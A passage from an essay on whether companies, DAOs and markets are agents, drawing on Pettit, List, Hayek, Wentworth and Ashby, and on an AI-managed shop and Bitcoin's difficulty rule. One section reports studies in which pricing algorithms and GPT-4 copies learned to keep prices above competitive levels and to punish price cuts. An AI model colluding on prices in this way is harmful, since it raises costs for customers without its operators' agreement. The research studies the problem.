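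The two accounts describe a company without a human manager differently. At the San Francisco shop, employees carry out Luna's instructions knowing that they are helping to run the business. On Pettit's account, they could still make up a group with Luna as its voice, meaning that they accept Luna's directions as the group's own. Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could form around a single spokesman like this. But Pettit warns that a group under a dictator may be just one individual with many helpers, and the same doubt applies to a shop under Luna.

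If the company had no employees either, as the draft Delaware law would allow, and no other people took part in its work, it wouldn't be a group agent in Pettit's human sense. It might still be an agent, since he counts the robot that stands up bottles as one. For List, losing the last employee matters less, provided that the software meets the three conditions. The company would then be an AI agent with a company's legal form, and we wouldn't need a theory of groups to explain it.

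That theory would become useful again if several AI systems sat on the board. If three of them voted as Anna, Ben and Carla did, their majority votes would contradict each other just as before, and the company would need a way to resolve the conflict.

### Agents that cannot answer for what they do

In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company but, as List recounts from Pettit's work, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Theorists call this a *responsibility gap*, and many of them would close it by holding the company itself responsible.

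List points out that the wish to close a gap can't show that something deserves blame. A hurricane may do enormous damage with nobody at fault, and we don't hold the hurricane responsible. Being an agent isn't enough either, because many animals pursue goals without being able to ask whether they should. List therefore sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments.
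- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee that can stop a project, and outsiders can challenge a decision, hear the company's reasons and sometimes get the decision changed. One may object that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. List answers that it doesn't matter how the company comes to respond, as long as it responds as a whole.

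Removing the human managers makes the first condition harder to check. Suppose Luna finds a cheaper candle that gives off harmful fumes. To meet the condition, Luna would have to treat the danger to customers as a reason not to order it, even if the candle would sell well and nobody would trace the harm to the shop. A well-written message about customer safety would be weak evidence, because the system must also act on its judgments. List sees no obstacle in principle to an AI system meeting all three conditions, but he thinks pursuing goals is far from enough to meet them.

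He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems meet the conditions or their legal representatives take full responsibility. He also suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. People who design a system, operate it or authorise its use also remain answerable for their own part in what it does. A company could therefore be an agent while people bear all the responsibility for its actions.

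### The four cases and the need for one voice

A thermostat arguably meets List's three conditions in a minimal way, since it registers the temperature, stores a target and acts on the difference. It is closer to the sunflower than to the robot by Pettit's stricter standard, because it adjusts to changes in only one quantity. It also has no members whose judgments it could combine.

The program in a **pegging protocol** is in the same position while it follows a fixed rule. A learning controller would be more like the robot. Adding the borrowers doesn't produce a group agent. A borrower who has read the documentation knows that repaying her loan will help push the price up, so she knowingly contributes to the result, as a member would. But the program doesn't assign her a part in a common plan, and she doesn't accept one. She is more like a customer who knows that her purchase will help a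 shop meet its sales target.

Participants in an open market have no procedure for reaching a judgement on behalf of the market as a whole. According to Moen, Pettit himself accepts that talk of the bond market as an agent can be mere metaphor. Markets do remove inconsistencies, which a defender might cite as evidence of agency, but they do so without a collective judgement. If coffee costs much more in London than in New York, traders buy it in New York and sell it in London until the gap is no wider than the cost of shipping. Each trader is after the profit, and nobody has to decide which of the two prices the market should give up. Hayek distinguished organisations from orders such as the market on related grounds.

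Unlike the market, the software-managed company has a single source of decisions, which others carry out in its name. Whether it judges as a unit depends on what happens when those decisions conflict. Suppose Luna promised one supplier to stop selling candles and then ordered a hundred from another. If Luna noticed the conflict and cancelled the order or withdrew the promise, that would be some evidence of a unified view. If both commitments stood, the company would not be judging as a unit, even though it has a single manager.

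Pettit thinks promises matter a great deal for group agents. A person who says she intends to do something can later explain that she was mistaken about her intention. A board can't use this excuse, because its authorised statement creates the company's intention. The same would hold for Luna's statements if the owners and staff accepted them as the company's word. The law has its own rules about when a company counts as a person and what it intends, and they don't depend on whether the company's commitments are consistent.

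### Organisations run by token-holders' votes

In a DAO, such as the one that votes on Curve's settings, members usually get votes by holding tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes the most common arrangement as a yes-or-no vote on each proposal, with one vote per token. Holders can delegate their votes. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) leaves open whether such an organisation has group agency or can intend anything.

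Adding up votes doesn't by itself give a DAO unified judgments, because counting them separately on each proposal can produce the discursive dilemma. Suppose a DAO has $12 million in reserve and can add to it only by raising fees. Its three token holders vote on whether to keep at least $10 million in reserve, whether to spend $4 million on a new lending market, and whether to raise fees.

| Holder | Tokens | Keep $10 million? | Spend $4 million? | Raise fees? |
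|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Second | 35 | No | Yes | No |
| Third | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens in favour | | 65 | 60 | 25 |

The first holder sees no need for higher fees because she would not spend the money, and the second sees none because he would let the reserve shrink. Each holder's views are consistent, but the DAO has now decided to keep a reserve of $10 million, to spend it down to $8 million, and not to raise fees to make up the difference.

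With three holders, only a very unequal distribution of tokens reliably prevents this. If one holder has more than half of the tokens, the results will be as consistent as she is, but the DAO's judgments will just be hers. If nobody has as much as half, any two can outvote the third, and the same clash can occur. Delegation may restore consistency if most of the votes go to one delegate, but then the DAO's judgments will be that delegate's.

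A DAO can make its decisions more consistent by changing how it prepares its votes. Pettit suggests that a committee could work out the consistent combinations in advance and let the members choose among them. In the example, holders would choose among spending with higher fees, spending with a smaller reserve, and not spending. Curve's members did something similar on a small scale when they changed two settings together. A DAO's members could also appoint someone to check each new proposal against earlier decisions and reopen one of those decisions if the proposal conflicts with it.

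A DAO that regularly judges as a unit has a good claim to be a group agent, one that acts partly through its pegging program. A DAO that only counts votes is closer to a crowd with a shared bank account. If the members of either gave up their power to vote, nobody would be left to decide which of two conflicting rules to drop.

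## The view that a market is an order without an aim

If two roasters in an open market are both counting on the same hundred sacks of coffee, nobody decides which should give way. The price rises until one of them buys less. Hayek thought it was a mistake to ask what the market is trying to achieve by this.

### Orders with and without a maker

Hayek's *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981, first published in 1964) described two ways in which many people's activities can fit together. In an *organisation*, somebody arranges the parts according to a plan, as a café manager does when drawing up shifts. In a *spontaneous order*, people respond to their own circumstances under common rules, producing a pattern that nobody planned. Language is a standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* points out that it would make no sense to call a language optimally efficient,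 although languages adapt well to what their speakers need to say.

In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek added that a made order serves its maker's purpose. A company's founders want it to sell coffee at a profit, so we can ask whether a department helps with that. We can't judge the parts of a market this way. A grower wants a high price and a roaster wants a low one. A nurse buys coffee to stay awake on a night shift, while a speculator buys it to resell at a profit. The market helps all of them, but it has no aim of its own that could decide between theirs when they conflict.

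Hayek also thought that nobody could take over the job of arranging prices and deliveries, because they respond to facts that different people know, such as how one hillside drains or how much stock a café has left. An organiser could use only the facts that reached her. Hayek compared such an order to iron filings around a magnet, where we can predict the general shape of the pattern but not the position of each filing. People who understand the forces at work in a market can influence the pattern, chiefly by changing the law, but they can't choose the details.

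A market's rules therefore differ from a company's. A company tells Ben to open the shop at eight, while the rules of a market require anyone who has sold coffee to deliver it but leave open who sells to whom.

On this account, the thermostat and the software-managed company are both made things, and the San Francisco shop is still an organisation when Luna draws up the shifts. The pegging protocol is a mixed case. Its program has makers with a purpose and is meant to fix the price, but that price is one detail of the spontaneous order formed by the trading around it. Hayek's argument allows for this, but it explains why the makers can't simply announce the price and must give other people an incentive to support it.

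Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* sets out the objection that an executive's new policy for handling paperwork looks like a made order from inside the company, but from further away looks like one of many experiments that show what works in the economy. Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009) restates the critics' conclusion that made and spontaneous orders differ only in point of view, and adds that Hayek himself had written about planning a society's general rules.

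The example doesn't prove that much. The policy still serves the executive's purpose when we look at it from far away. We have only shifted our attention to something larger, the competition between companies' policies, which no executive arranged. Similarly, the founders of a coffee exchange design its trading rules to earn fees, but they don't set the price of coffee.

A more serious problem is that "it has no aim" doesn't follow from "nobody made it". Hayek himself said that a spontaneous order resembles an organism more than an organisation. Nobody made the first bacterium, yet on the view that agents are systems that maintain themselves, a bacterium has aims. The lack of a maker therefore shows only that a market hasn't inherited somebody else's purpose. To find out whether it has its own, we have to ask whether its behaviour fits any single purpose.

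### What "the market reacted" abbreviates

Hayek warned that phrases such as "society acts" or "the economy allocates" suggest, before any argument is made, that somebody is doing the acting. Physicists can say that one body acts on another without misleading anyone in this way. Individualists about markets treat such phrases as abbreviations. To them, "the coffee market reacted to the frost" means that some roasters bought early, some growers held back their sacks, and sellers found they could charge more. Someone who had the full list of who did what would learn nothing more from hearing that the market had reacted.

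Moen makes the same kind of argument about companies, but it is stronger for markets, because new coffee traders don't inherit a recorded policy from old ones, as a company's new directors may. Traders do respond to a price that no single trader set, but this doesn't make the market an extra trader, just as a traffic jam that no single driver caused isn't an extra driver because drivers respond to it.

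In many models, economists replace all the buyers in a country with one imaginary consumer, the *representative individual*, who has the whole country's income and decides how to spend it. If this substitution always worked, a market would behave as though it had one set of preferences, and Dennett's idea of a real pattern would give us some reason to take those preferences literally.

### Sensible people and strange totals

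In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu found that very few restrictions apply to total demand even if every person in an economy chooses consistently. Total demand must change without sudden jumps as prices change, and it must depend only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing. The value of what people want to buy must also equal the value of what they want to sell. If there are at least as many people as goods, and no price gets too close to zero, any pattern of shortages and surpluses that meets these conditions could come from some group of people who each choose consistently.

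This is possible because a price change also makes some people richer and others poorer. Suppose a grower owns 30 sacks of coffee and a baker owns 30 crates of bread. At any price, the grower wants to consume two sacks of coffee for each crate of bread, and the baker wants to consume two crates of bread for each sack of coffee. When a sack costs one crate, the grower keeps 20 sacks and sells 10, the amount the baker wants to buy. When a sack costs two crates, the grower is richer and can afford more of both goods, so he keeps 24 sacks and offers only 6.

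| Price of a sack, in crates | Sacks offered | Sacks wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 12 | Surplus of 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Balance |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | Shortage of 1.5 |

If the price of coffee rises above one crate, coffee runs short, and the shortage tends to push the price up further. If the price falls below one crate, there is a surplus, which tends to push it down further. The market has a point of balance but moves away from it once disturbed. Nobody in the example makes a mistake or thinks that expensive coffee is better. So even the modest suggestion that markets aim at balance doesn't follow from traders being sensible.

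Alan Kirman further concluded in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that even when an imaginary consumer reproduces a country's total purchases exactly, that consumer may prefer one situation to another while every real person prefers the reverse. This can happen because economists infer the imaginary consumer's preferences from the totals, which depend on how money is distributed as well as on people's tastes. A government that judged a tax reform by these preferences might therefore adopt one that every citizen disliked. One could still call them the market's preferences, but they wouldn't summarise the preferences of the people in it.

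People generally do buy less coffee when it becomes more expensive, and these results don't show that real markets usually behave strangely. The results are a little awkward for individualists, because we can predict almost nothing about how a market will respond just from knowing that every trader is rational. We also have to know what the traders want and own, though these are still facts about traders.

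### Two traders without a single ranking

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Theorists of rational choice often argue that if nobody can exploit a system through a series of trades, it must act as if it were maximising a single score, called a utility function. Wentworth's counterexample is a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. He thinks a market works like this.

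Suppose two traders can end up with any of three arrangements, and each cares only about their own payoff.

| Arrangement | First trader's payoff | Second trader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 |
| X+ | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Two traders who can each block a change will move from arrangement X to X+, because both gain. The first trader blocks any move to Y, and the second blocks any move away from Y. No single score can describe the pair's choices. They never move between X and Y, so neither arrangement can score higher than the other. The same is true of Y and X+. All three arrangements would therefore need the same score, but then the pair would have no reason to move from X to X+.

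Yet nobody can exploit them, because each move they accept leaves both at least as well off as before. No series of such moves can leave either worse off than at the start. Wentworth argues that such a committee can reproduce any consistent preferences over a finite number of options, including those with gaps like the one between X and Y.

In an actual market, much depends on who holds the wealth. Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets and optimization* (2023) illustrates this with two traders, Alice and Bob, who trade peppers and mushrooms. Doubling her peppers is worth as much to Alice as quadrupling her mushrooms, and Bob's tastes are the reverse. When a mushroom costs three peppers, Alice holds six peppers for every mushroom and Bob holds one and a half. (These figures correct the dialogue's, which don't fit its stated price, but the correction doesn't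 change the point.)

An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 20,000 mushrooms and 120,000 peppers, she accepts, because she needs only about 50,000 peppers to agree. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 20,000 mushrooms and 30,000 peppers, he refuses, because he needs at least 90,000. The price before the offer is the same in both cases, so someone who saw only prices couldn't tell what "the market" would accept.

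Soares replies that we may be asking about the wrong preferences, since a market could have preferences about who gets the peppers as well as how many there are. That explains why the two cases differ, but X, Y and X+ already specify what each trader gets, and the pair still has no single ranking of them. Soares therefore also needs the argument that clever traders wouldn't leave things that way.

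### How a contract can make one agent out of two

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, accepts this argument and withdraws part of the earlier one. Suppose the traders expect to start with X half the time and get one chance to switch to Y, and to start with Y the other half and get one chance to switch to X+. If they veto both switches, they end up with X half the time and Y the other half, and each trader averages 2.

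The two traders could sign a contract before they know which situation they will face. The first promises not to block a move from X to Y, and the second promises not to block a move from Y to X+. They then end up with Y half the time and X+ half the time, so each averages 2.25. Together they also act like a single agent that ranks X+ above Y and Y above X.

The contract doesn't suit every set of odds. If they expected to start from Y 80 per cent of the time, the second trader would have to give way far more often than the first, and her average would fall from 2.6 to 1.8. But they could let chance decide whether her promise binds her. If it had a one in four chance of binding her, her average would rise from 2.6 to 2.7 and his from 1.4 to 1.5.

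Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and they assume that the traders agree on how likely each offer is. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that traders can avoid the loss without adopting a single ranking. They can look ahead and reject any series of moves if another available series would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. A pair at X who knew that Y would be followed by an offer of X+ would accept both moves. Wentworth answered that traders often don't know what offers will come. Thornley replied that they could then compare the chances of each outcome, though other commenters questioned whether that avoids every loss.

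Somebody has to arrange the contract, which matters more to the question of whether markets are agents. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a business opportunity. If a market has no single set of preferences, a third party could in principle design the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. But two coffee traders who bind themselves this way have made something for a purpose, which Hayek would call an organisation. Traders may be able to build an agent out of part of a market, but that doesn't mean there was an agent before they agreed, and the world's coffee traders are a long way from such an agreement.

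Designers can also give a market an aim from the start. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes learning systems in which many simple programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous holder, acts, collects any reward, and then sells the right to the next winner. For example, one program might pay 5 for the right, steer a robot to a locked door, and sell the right for 8 to a program that unlocks the door and collects a reward of 10. Both programs profit and can bid more next time, while programs whose actions don't help earn a reward run out of money.

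The robot's market has prices, property and bankruptcies, and it is also how a single agent makes its decisions. So buying and selling don't rule out a common aim. The robot's market has one because a designer decides what earns a reward, whereas the money in the coffee market comes from buyers who want different things.

### Programs that keep a price up

Pricing software on ordinary markets is harder to classify. Each seller's program aims to increase that seller's profit, but programs can learn to behave in ways that protect both sellers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their main simulation, two programs sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous round.

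The programs started with no information about the market. Each kept a table that estimated how profitable every price was after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, for a total of 3,375 estimates. At first, each program mostly tried prices at random, then relied increasingly on its estimates as it learned. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

Sellers who each considered only the current round would have charged about 1.47, and a single owner of both products about 1.92. The programs settled on prices in between. Across a wide range of learning settings, they earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a single owner would have made over competing sellers. In the main setting, the figure was about 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

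High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to about where they had been. Under the model's demand formula, each seller earns 0.32 a round if both charge 1.77. A seller that drops to 1.60 earns 0.35 for one round, but a single round at the competitive price would then cost it about 0.10, so a price cut that brings such a response is unprofitable.

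Critics have questioned how much of this would happen outside the simulation. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take almost five years, and real customers and rivals would change in the meantime. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that competition brought prices down much further when a program also worked out what it would have earned at the prices it didn't charge. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, traced high prices in their own simulations to programs that stopped exploring too early. If they are right, some apparent collusion happens because programs fail to find a profitable price cut.

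The forced price cut is good evidence against this explanation for Calvano and colleagues' main case, though it can't show what commercial software does. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations. They had no list of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred its use from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This fits the idea that the programs learned to avoid competing, but the researchers couldn't examine how the programs worked.

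Language models do not need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, set prices in a similar simulated market. Each copy received past results, its own notes and written instructions to pursue long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, but within a few hundred rounds the models were charging well above the competitive price. When the researchers added a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, the models charged less, but still more than the competitive price. The models' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Because such plans may not show what produced a price, the researchers altered the text and found that mentions of price wars did influence what the models charged.

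### One actor or two?

Together, the two programs in the first experiment hold a price steady and bring it back after a disturbance, much as a thermostat does with temperature. Neither program does this alone. If goal-seeking feedback were enough for agency, there would be a reasonable case for calling the pair an agent, and a stronger case than for the coffee market, because the programs' tables determine the price to which they return.

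A change in costs could show whether two sellers' pricing programs are one actor. Suppose one seller's costs rose so much that total profit would be highest if it closed and the other served all the customers. A single owner of both would close it. Two programs that each learn from their own profit would not, since the one that closed would earn nothing. They maintain the high price only as long as doing so is profitable for each of them separately, so their joint behaviour doesn't follow a joint aim.

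A human cartel can pass this test. Its members may pay the high-cost firm to stay closed, divide up the customers again when demand changes, and argue about whether last year's agreement still makes sense. A cartel that did these things regularly would be an organisation with decisions of its own, and perhaps a group agent by List and Pettit's standards. The programs have a stable arrangement but no such organisation, like two neighbours who each keep quiet at night because the other would retaliate against noise.

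Language models might come closer to a cartel if they could write to each other. They could propose a division of customers, object to it and settle on another. Fish and colleagues' models only saw each other's prices, so their experiment doesn't test this.

### What remains when the traders are programs

Individualists explain a statement like "the market reacted" by describing what traders did. If the traders are programs, it is less clear that anyone acted. Econlib defines a spontaneous order of human actions as "an unintended order of intentional action", but a program that consists of a table of 3,375 numbers seems to have few intentions, if any.

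An individualist could say that the programs act. Davis's account of the basic agents in an economy, those not made up of further agents, allows this. He identifies a basic agent by its collection of decision rules, which it ranks and revises by adding or dropping rules according to how well they perform. His account is meant for human beings, but his example is a simulated stock market whose traders are programs. A learning pricing program does something similar, although by the causal test it stops being an agent once its owner freezes its table.

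Another answer is that the people behind the programs act. A shopkeeper chooses the software, tells it to maximise profit, and can switch it off. Fish and colleagues found that a single sentence in her instructions may also affect the price. But two shopkeepers who never spoke and don't know what their programs have learned haven't agreed to keep prices up. Similarly, if a woman lets a fierce dog off its lead and it bites someone, she may have to pay for the damage because she released it, even though she didn't do the biting herself.

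In some markets, it may be most accurate to say that no one chooses the price. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, set up auctions in which programs made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. The programs didn't learn, remember or plan, but their trades captured nearly all the available gains, about as much as human traders did in the same auctions. Without the restriction, they did worse. The order came mostly from the rules of the auction and the limits on what each program could pay or accept.

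Hayek can accept this result more easily than an individualist who insists on intentions. His iron filings don't know the rules they follow, and he thought people don't know most of theirs either. Econlib likewise has a broader definition of spontaneous order that requires only many separate components and a pattern that no coordinator arranged. An individualist has to give up the assumption that every item on the list behind "the market reacted" is somebody's decision. Some items may be more like the movements of water behind "the river rose". On a coffee exchange where growers trade with learning programs and random bidders, a complete account of one morning's price would include decisions, learned responses and chance.

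## What “self-regulating” means when no person decides

People call a coffee market self-regulating when nobody chooses the price. They use the same word for a thermostat, for lawyers who discipline other lawyers, and for a club that votes on its own constitution. The word has at least five meanings:

1. The system holds some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.
2. It runs without an outside administrator, as a clock does between windings.
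3. It polices its own members, as a bar association does when it strikes off a dishonest lawyer.
4. It changes its own rules, as the club does.
5. It chooses its own ends, as a lawyer does when she gives up the law to keep bees.

A system can do one of these things without the others. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine as the piston moved up and down. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the engine ran without him, but the string didn't hold the engine's speed steady. A nurse can keep a patient's blood pressure steady by adjusting a drip by hand, but only while she is there to do it.

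Systems also differ in how long they can run unattended. *Organization, Anticipation, and Closure in Markets and Science* cites Immanuel Kant's point that the parts of a clock work for each other but do not make each other, so someone outside the clock has to repair it.

### Smith, Polanyi and Wiener on markets

Smith also described a process that keeps the price of a good near what he called its natural price, the wages, rent and ordinary profit it takes to bring the good to market. When buyers pay more than this, people move land and labour into the trade, supply grows, and the price falls. When buyers pay less, some producers leave and the price rises. The historian Otto Mayr argued in *Adam Smith and the Concept of the Feedback System* (1971) that Smith had described a closed feedback loop.

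In *The Origins of Feedback Control*, Mayr (1970) traces the engineering idea of feedback through water clocks, thermostats and windmill controls, and notes that some economic behaviour has the same circular pattern of cause and effect. The historian David Wootton, quoted in Heller's *Wootton, Mayr, David Hume, Adam Smith on Feedback Machines and Social Science*, suggests that the Greeks and Romans had no general theory of economic behaviour because they had no machines with feedback. But Greek engineers in Alexandria used a float valve to keep the flow in a water clock even, so a lack of machines can't be the whole explanation.

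The economic historian Karl Polanyi used "self-regulating market" in a different sense. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), it means an economy directed by prices alone, with no government managing production or incomes. This is a claim about who runs the economy, and he thought it was never quite true, because governments had to build such markets and keep them going. In 1834, for example, the British Parliament cut back poor relief, which pushed more people to live by selling their labour.

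Polanyi also thought that people would not put up with such an economy for long, because it treats labour, land and money as goods produced for sale. Coffee growers can plant fewer trees when the price of coffee falls, but nobody can produce fewer workers when wages fall, and the existing workers still have to eat. They demand factory laws, tariffs or public relief, and governments step in again. Smith's loop could therefore work well for coffee even if Polanyi was right about the economy as a whole.

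Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, denied that free competition keeps prices steady. He treated the market as a game among ruthless players, drawing on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's game theory. With two players, the theory often yields a definite course of action, but with three or more, the players form coalitions and then betray them.

Suppose three coffee roasters can divide $300 in any way that two of them accept. Anna and Ben take $150 each. Carla, who has nothing, offers Anna $180 and keeps $120. Ben then offers Carla $150 and keeps the other $150. Two of the three can always do better by agreeing on a different division. Wiener thought that booms, slumps, revolutions and wars showed the same instability, and he concluded that there is "no homeostasis whatever".

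This goes too far, because dividing a fixed sum is not much like trading, where both sides can gain. In 1963 Gérard Debreu and the economist Herbert Scarf proved that as the number of traders in an exchange economy grows, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on shrinks towards those that competition would produce. Adding traders therefore improves matters in this kind of market, though Wiener expected it to make them worse. But the theorem doesn't show that prices will reach competitive levels, and they may not, as in the market of growers and bakers that moved away from its balance. Oliva's *The Road to Servomechanisms* describes how Hayek, unlike Wiener, went on to use cybernetic ideas to explain how social orders form.

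Wiener thought that small communities regulate themselves. In a country town, people who must go on living together look after the unfortunate and maintain the roads. A man who keeps cheating his neighbours meets their disapproval everywhere until he has to leave. The members keep the community's standards steady by policing each other. In a large society, the rich can escape this pressure through privacy, libel laws and control of the newspapers.

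Bitcoin's users have even more privacy than the rich in Wiener's large society, because they can use false names. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* that nobody can exclude a member on Bitcoin's behalf. The network enforces its rules on blocks, the batches of payments that miners add to the record, rather than on people. Each computer checks every new block and ignores it if it breaks the rules. A cheating miner loses the electricity he spent on the block and the reward he would have earned, but he can try again ten minutes later.

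### Can anything reorganise itself?

Changing its own rules seems to require more of a system than holding a quantity steady. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who had worked on the problem since the 1940s, argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can change its own rules. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) asked how the nervous system could be a strictly determinate physical system and still reorganise itself, which some people held was impossible.

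His mature answer came in Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* sets out the steps. By a system's organisation Ashby meant the rule that takes its present state $s_t$ to its next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t).$$

To reorganise itself, the system would have to change $f$. One might try to arrange this by letting the present state select which rule applies. But then a single longer rule, "in these states do this, in those states do that", describes everything the system does, and the longer rule never changes. Or something outside the system, in a state $a_t$, might select the rule:

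$$s_{t+1} = f_{a_t}(s_t).$$

Now the system's rule does change, but the change comes from outside the system. If we widen the boundary to include the source of that change, the larger system again follows one fixed rule.

The learning controller for the pegging protocol is an example. One part sets the borrowing rate, and another checks the price. When traders reverse, the part that checks the price gives the other part a new rule, but the two parts together always follow the same instructions.

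In 1948 Ashby had built a machine on this pattern, the homeostat, out of four linked units from Royal Air Force bomb controls. Each unit had a magnet that the others could push off centre. When a magnet moved too far, a higher level of the machine reset the connections at random, and the machine became stable again if the new connections happened to work. Jeffrey Goldstein, in his introduction to a reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper, explains that Ashby attributed all the machine's novelty to these random resets, not to an inborn power of change. A pegging program could use the same method. If it drew $K$, the strength of its response, at random from 0.25 and −0.25 whenever the price left the range from 0.90 to 1.10, it would need two draws on average to find the right sign, without any information about why traders had changed.

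The argument is valid, but it is too broad to settle whether an organisation changes its own rules in the ordinary sense. If human beings are physical systems that follow fixed laws, it also implies that no parliament has ever amended its own procedures. The notebook on Ashby expresses a similar doubt that this is what most people mean by self-organisation. Heinz von Foerster, another early cyberneticist, accepted the wider boundary. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, he argued that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, add that the same system can look self-organising or self-disorganising, depending on how finely an observer describes it.

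A less strict definition is more useful for organisations. An organisation changes its own rules if it keeps them in a form it consults, such as a written constitution or a number in a program, and its own procedures can rewrite them. A DAO that votes on its settings meets this definition, but a fixed pegging program, considered without the voters, does not.

Ashby's argument is still a good practical reason to look for whatever does the rewriting. In *More on self-organisation varieties*, Berrisford (2017) describes two tennis players who stop their match to agree on a new rule, then start again. Fishermen who share a fishing ground do the same when they leave their boats to agree on catch limits. Berrisford thinks that people must always step outside a system in this way to change it, and that no single action can belong both to the system and to the process that changes it.

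In markets, trading under a custom and changing that custom seem hard to separate. Suppose one coffee importer starts to pay after 60 days instead of 30, her competitors copy her, and within a few years everybody expects 60 days. Each late payment was part of an ordinary trade and also helped to change the custom, without anyone pausing trade to change it.

### A ladder of questions

We can find out how far an organisation regulates itself by asking who takes each action, who set the rule for it, who sets the target, and who may change any of these. These questions run from the lowest level of control to the highest, and the people or programs at each level limit what those at the level below can do.

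| Case | Who takes the action? | Who set the rule? | Who sets the target? | Who may change these? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The device | The manufacturer | The householder | The householder, within limits |
| Bitcoin's block timing | The program | Its inventor | Its inventor | Anyone, but only for those who agree |
| DAI's fee in 2019 | Voters | Nobody, as each change was a new decision | The founders | Voters |
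| RAI's rate | The program | Reflexer | The program, by Reflexer's formula | Token holders, with shrinking powers |
| Coffee market | Each trader | Legislators, courts and exchanges, in part | Each trader, for herself | The same authorities, and custom |
| San Francisco shop | Luna and the staff | Luna, for the most part | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

RAI's program follows a formula when it moves its own set-point. It has no way to decide that some other aim would be better, so it doesn't choose its own ends. The shop doesn't either, because Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit.

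Wiener proposed measuring a group's autonomy with a single number that compares the decisions entering it from outside with those made within it. The measure is simple, but it counts every decision equally. A pegging program that adjusts its rate every hour makes 8,760 changes in a year. If outsiders rewrite its formula four times in that year, more than 99.9 per cent of the decisions still come from inside, even though the four outside decisions determine all the others.

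The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who later launched the Ethereum network, made a better-known classification in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014). It sorts organisations by whether people or programs make the decisions at the centre, and whether people or programs do the work at the edges.

| | People at the edges | Programs at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **People at the centre** | An ordinary company | A factory with robots |
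| **A program at the centre** | A DAO | A fully artificial intelligence |

These four kinds all own something, which Buterin called internal capital. He classed online forums and software tools separately because they have none. He also distinguished a DAO from a *decentralised organisation*, in which people make the decisions by voting under rules that a program enforces. Members of a decentralised organisation who get together to push something through are using the system as intended, but Buterin thought this would be a fault in a DAO, because a DAO should in some sense decide for itself.

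Many organisations that now call themselves DAOs, including Curve's, would count only as decentralised organisations by this test. Ballandies and colleagues instead use "autonomous" to mean that members are free to act without asking permission. If thousands of people were free to act in an organisation whose program did almost nothing, it could score highly on their definition and poorly on Buterin's.

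Buterin's table covers the lower questions on the ladder but leaves out who may change the rules, a difficulty he saw himself. In March 2013 one version of Bitcoin's software accepted a block that another rejected, and the record split in two. Within hours, developers and the operators of large mining pools had agreed to go back to the older version, so a few people decided which record would survive, even though Bitcoin has a program at its centre.

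### How Bitcoin keeps time

Bitcoin's program aims to add a block every ten minutes or so. Miners compete for each block by making guesses at a puzzle, and the *difficulty* is a number that determines how many guesses it takes on average. More computing power means more guesses a second and faster blocks. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days, each computer on the network works out a new difficulty:

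$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{old}} \times \frac{14 \text{ days}}{\text{time taken}}.$$

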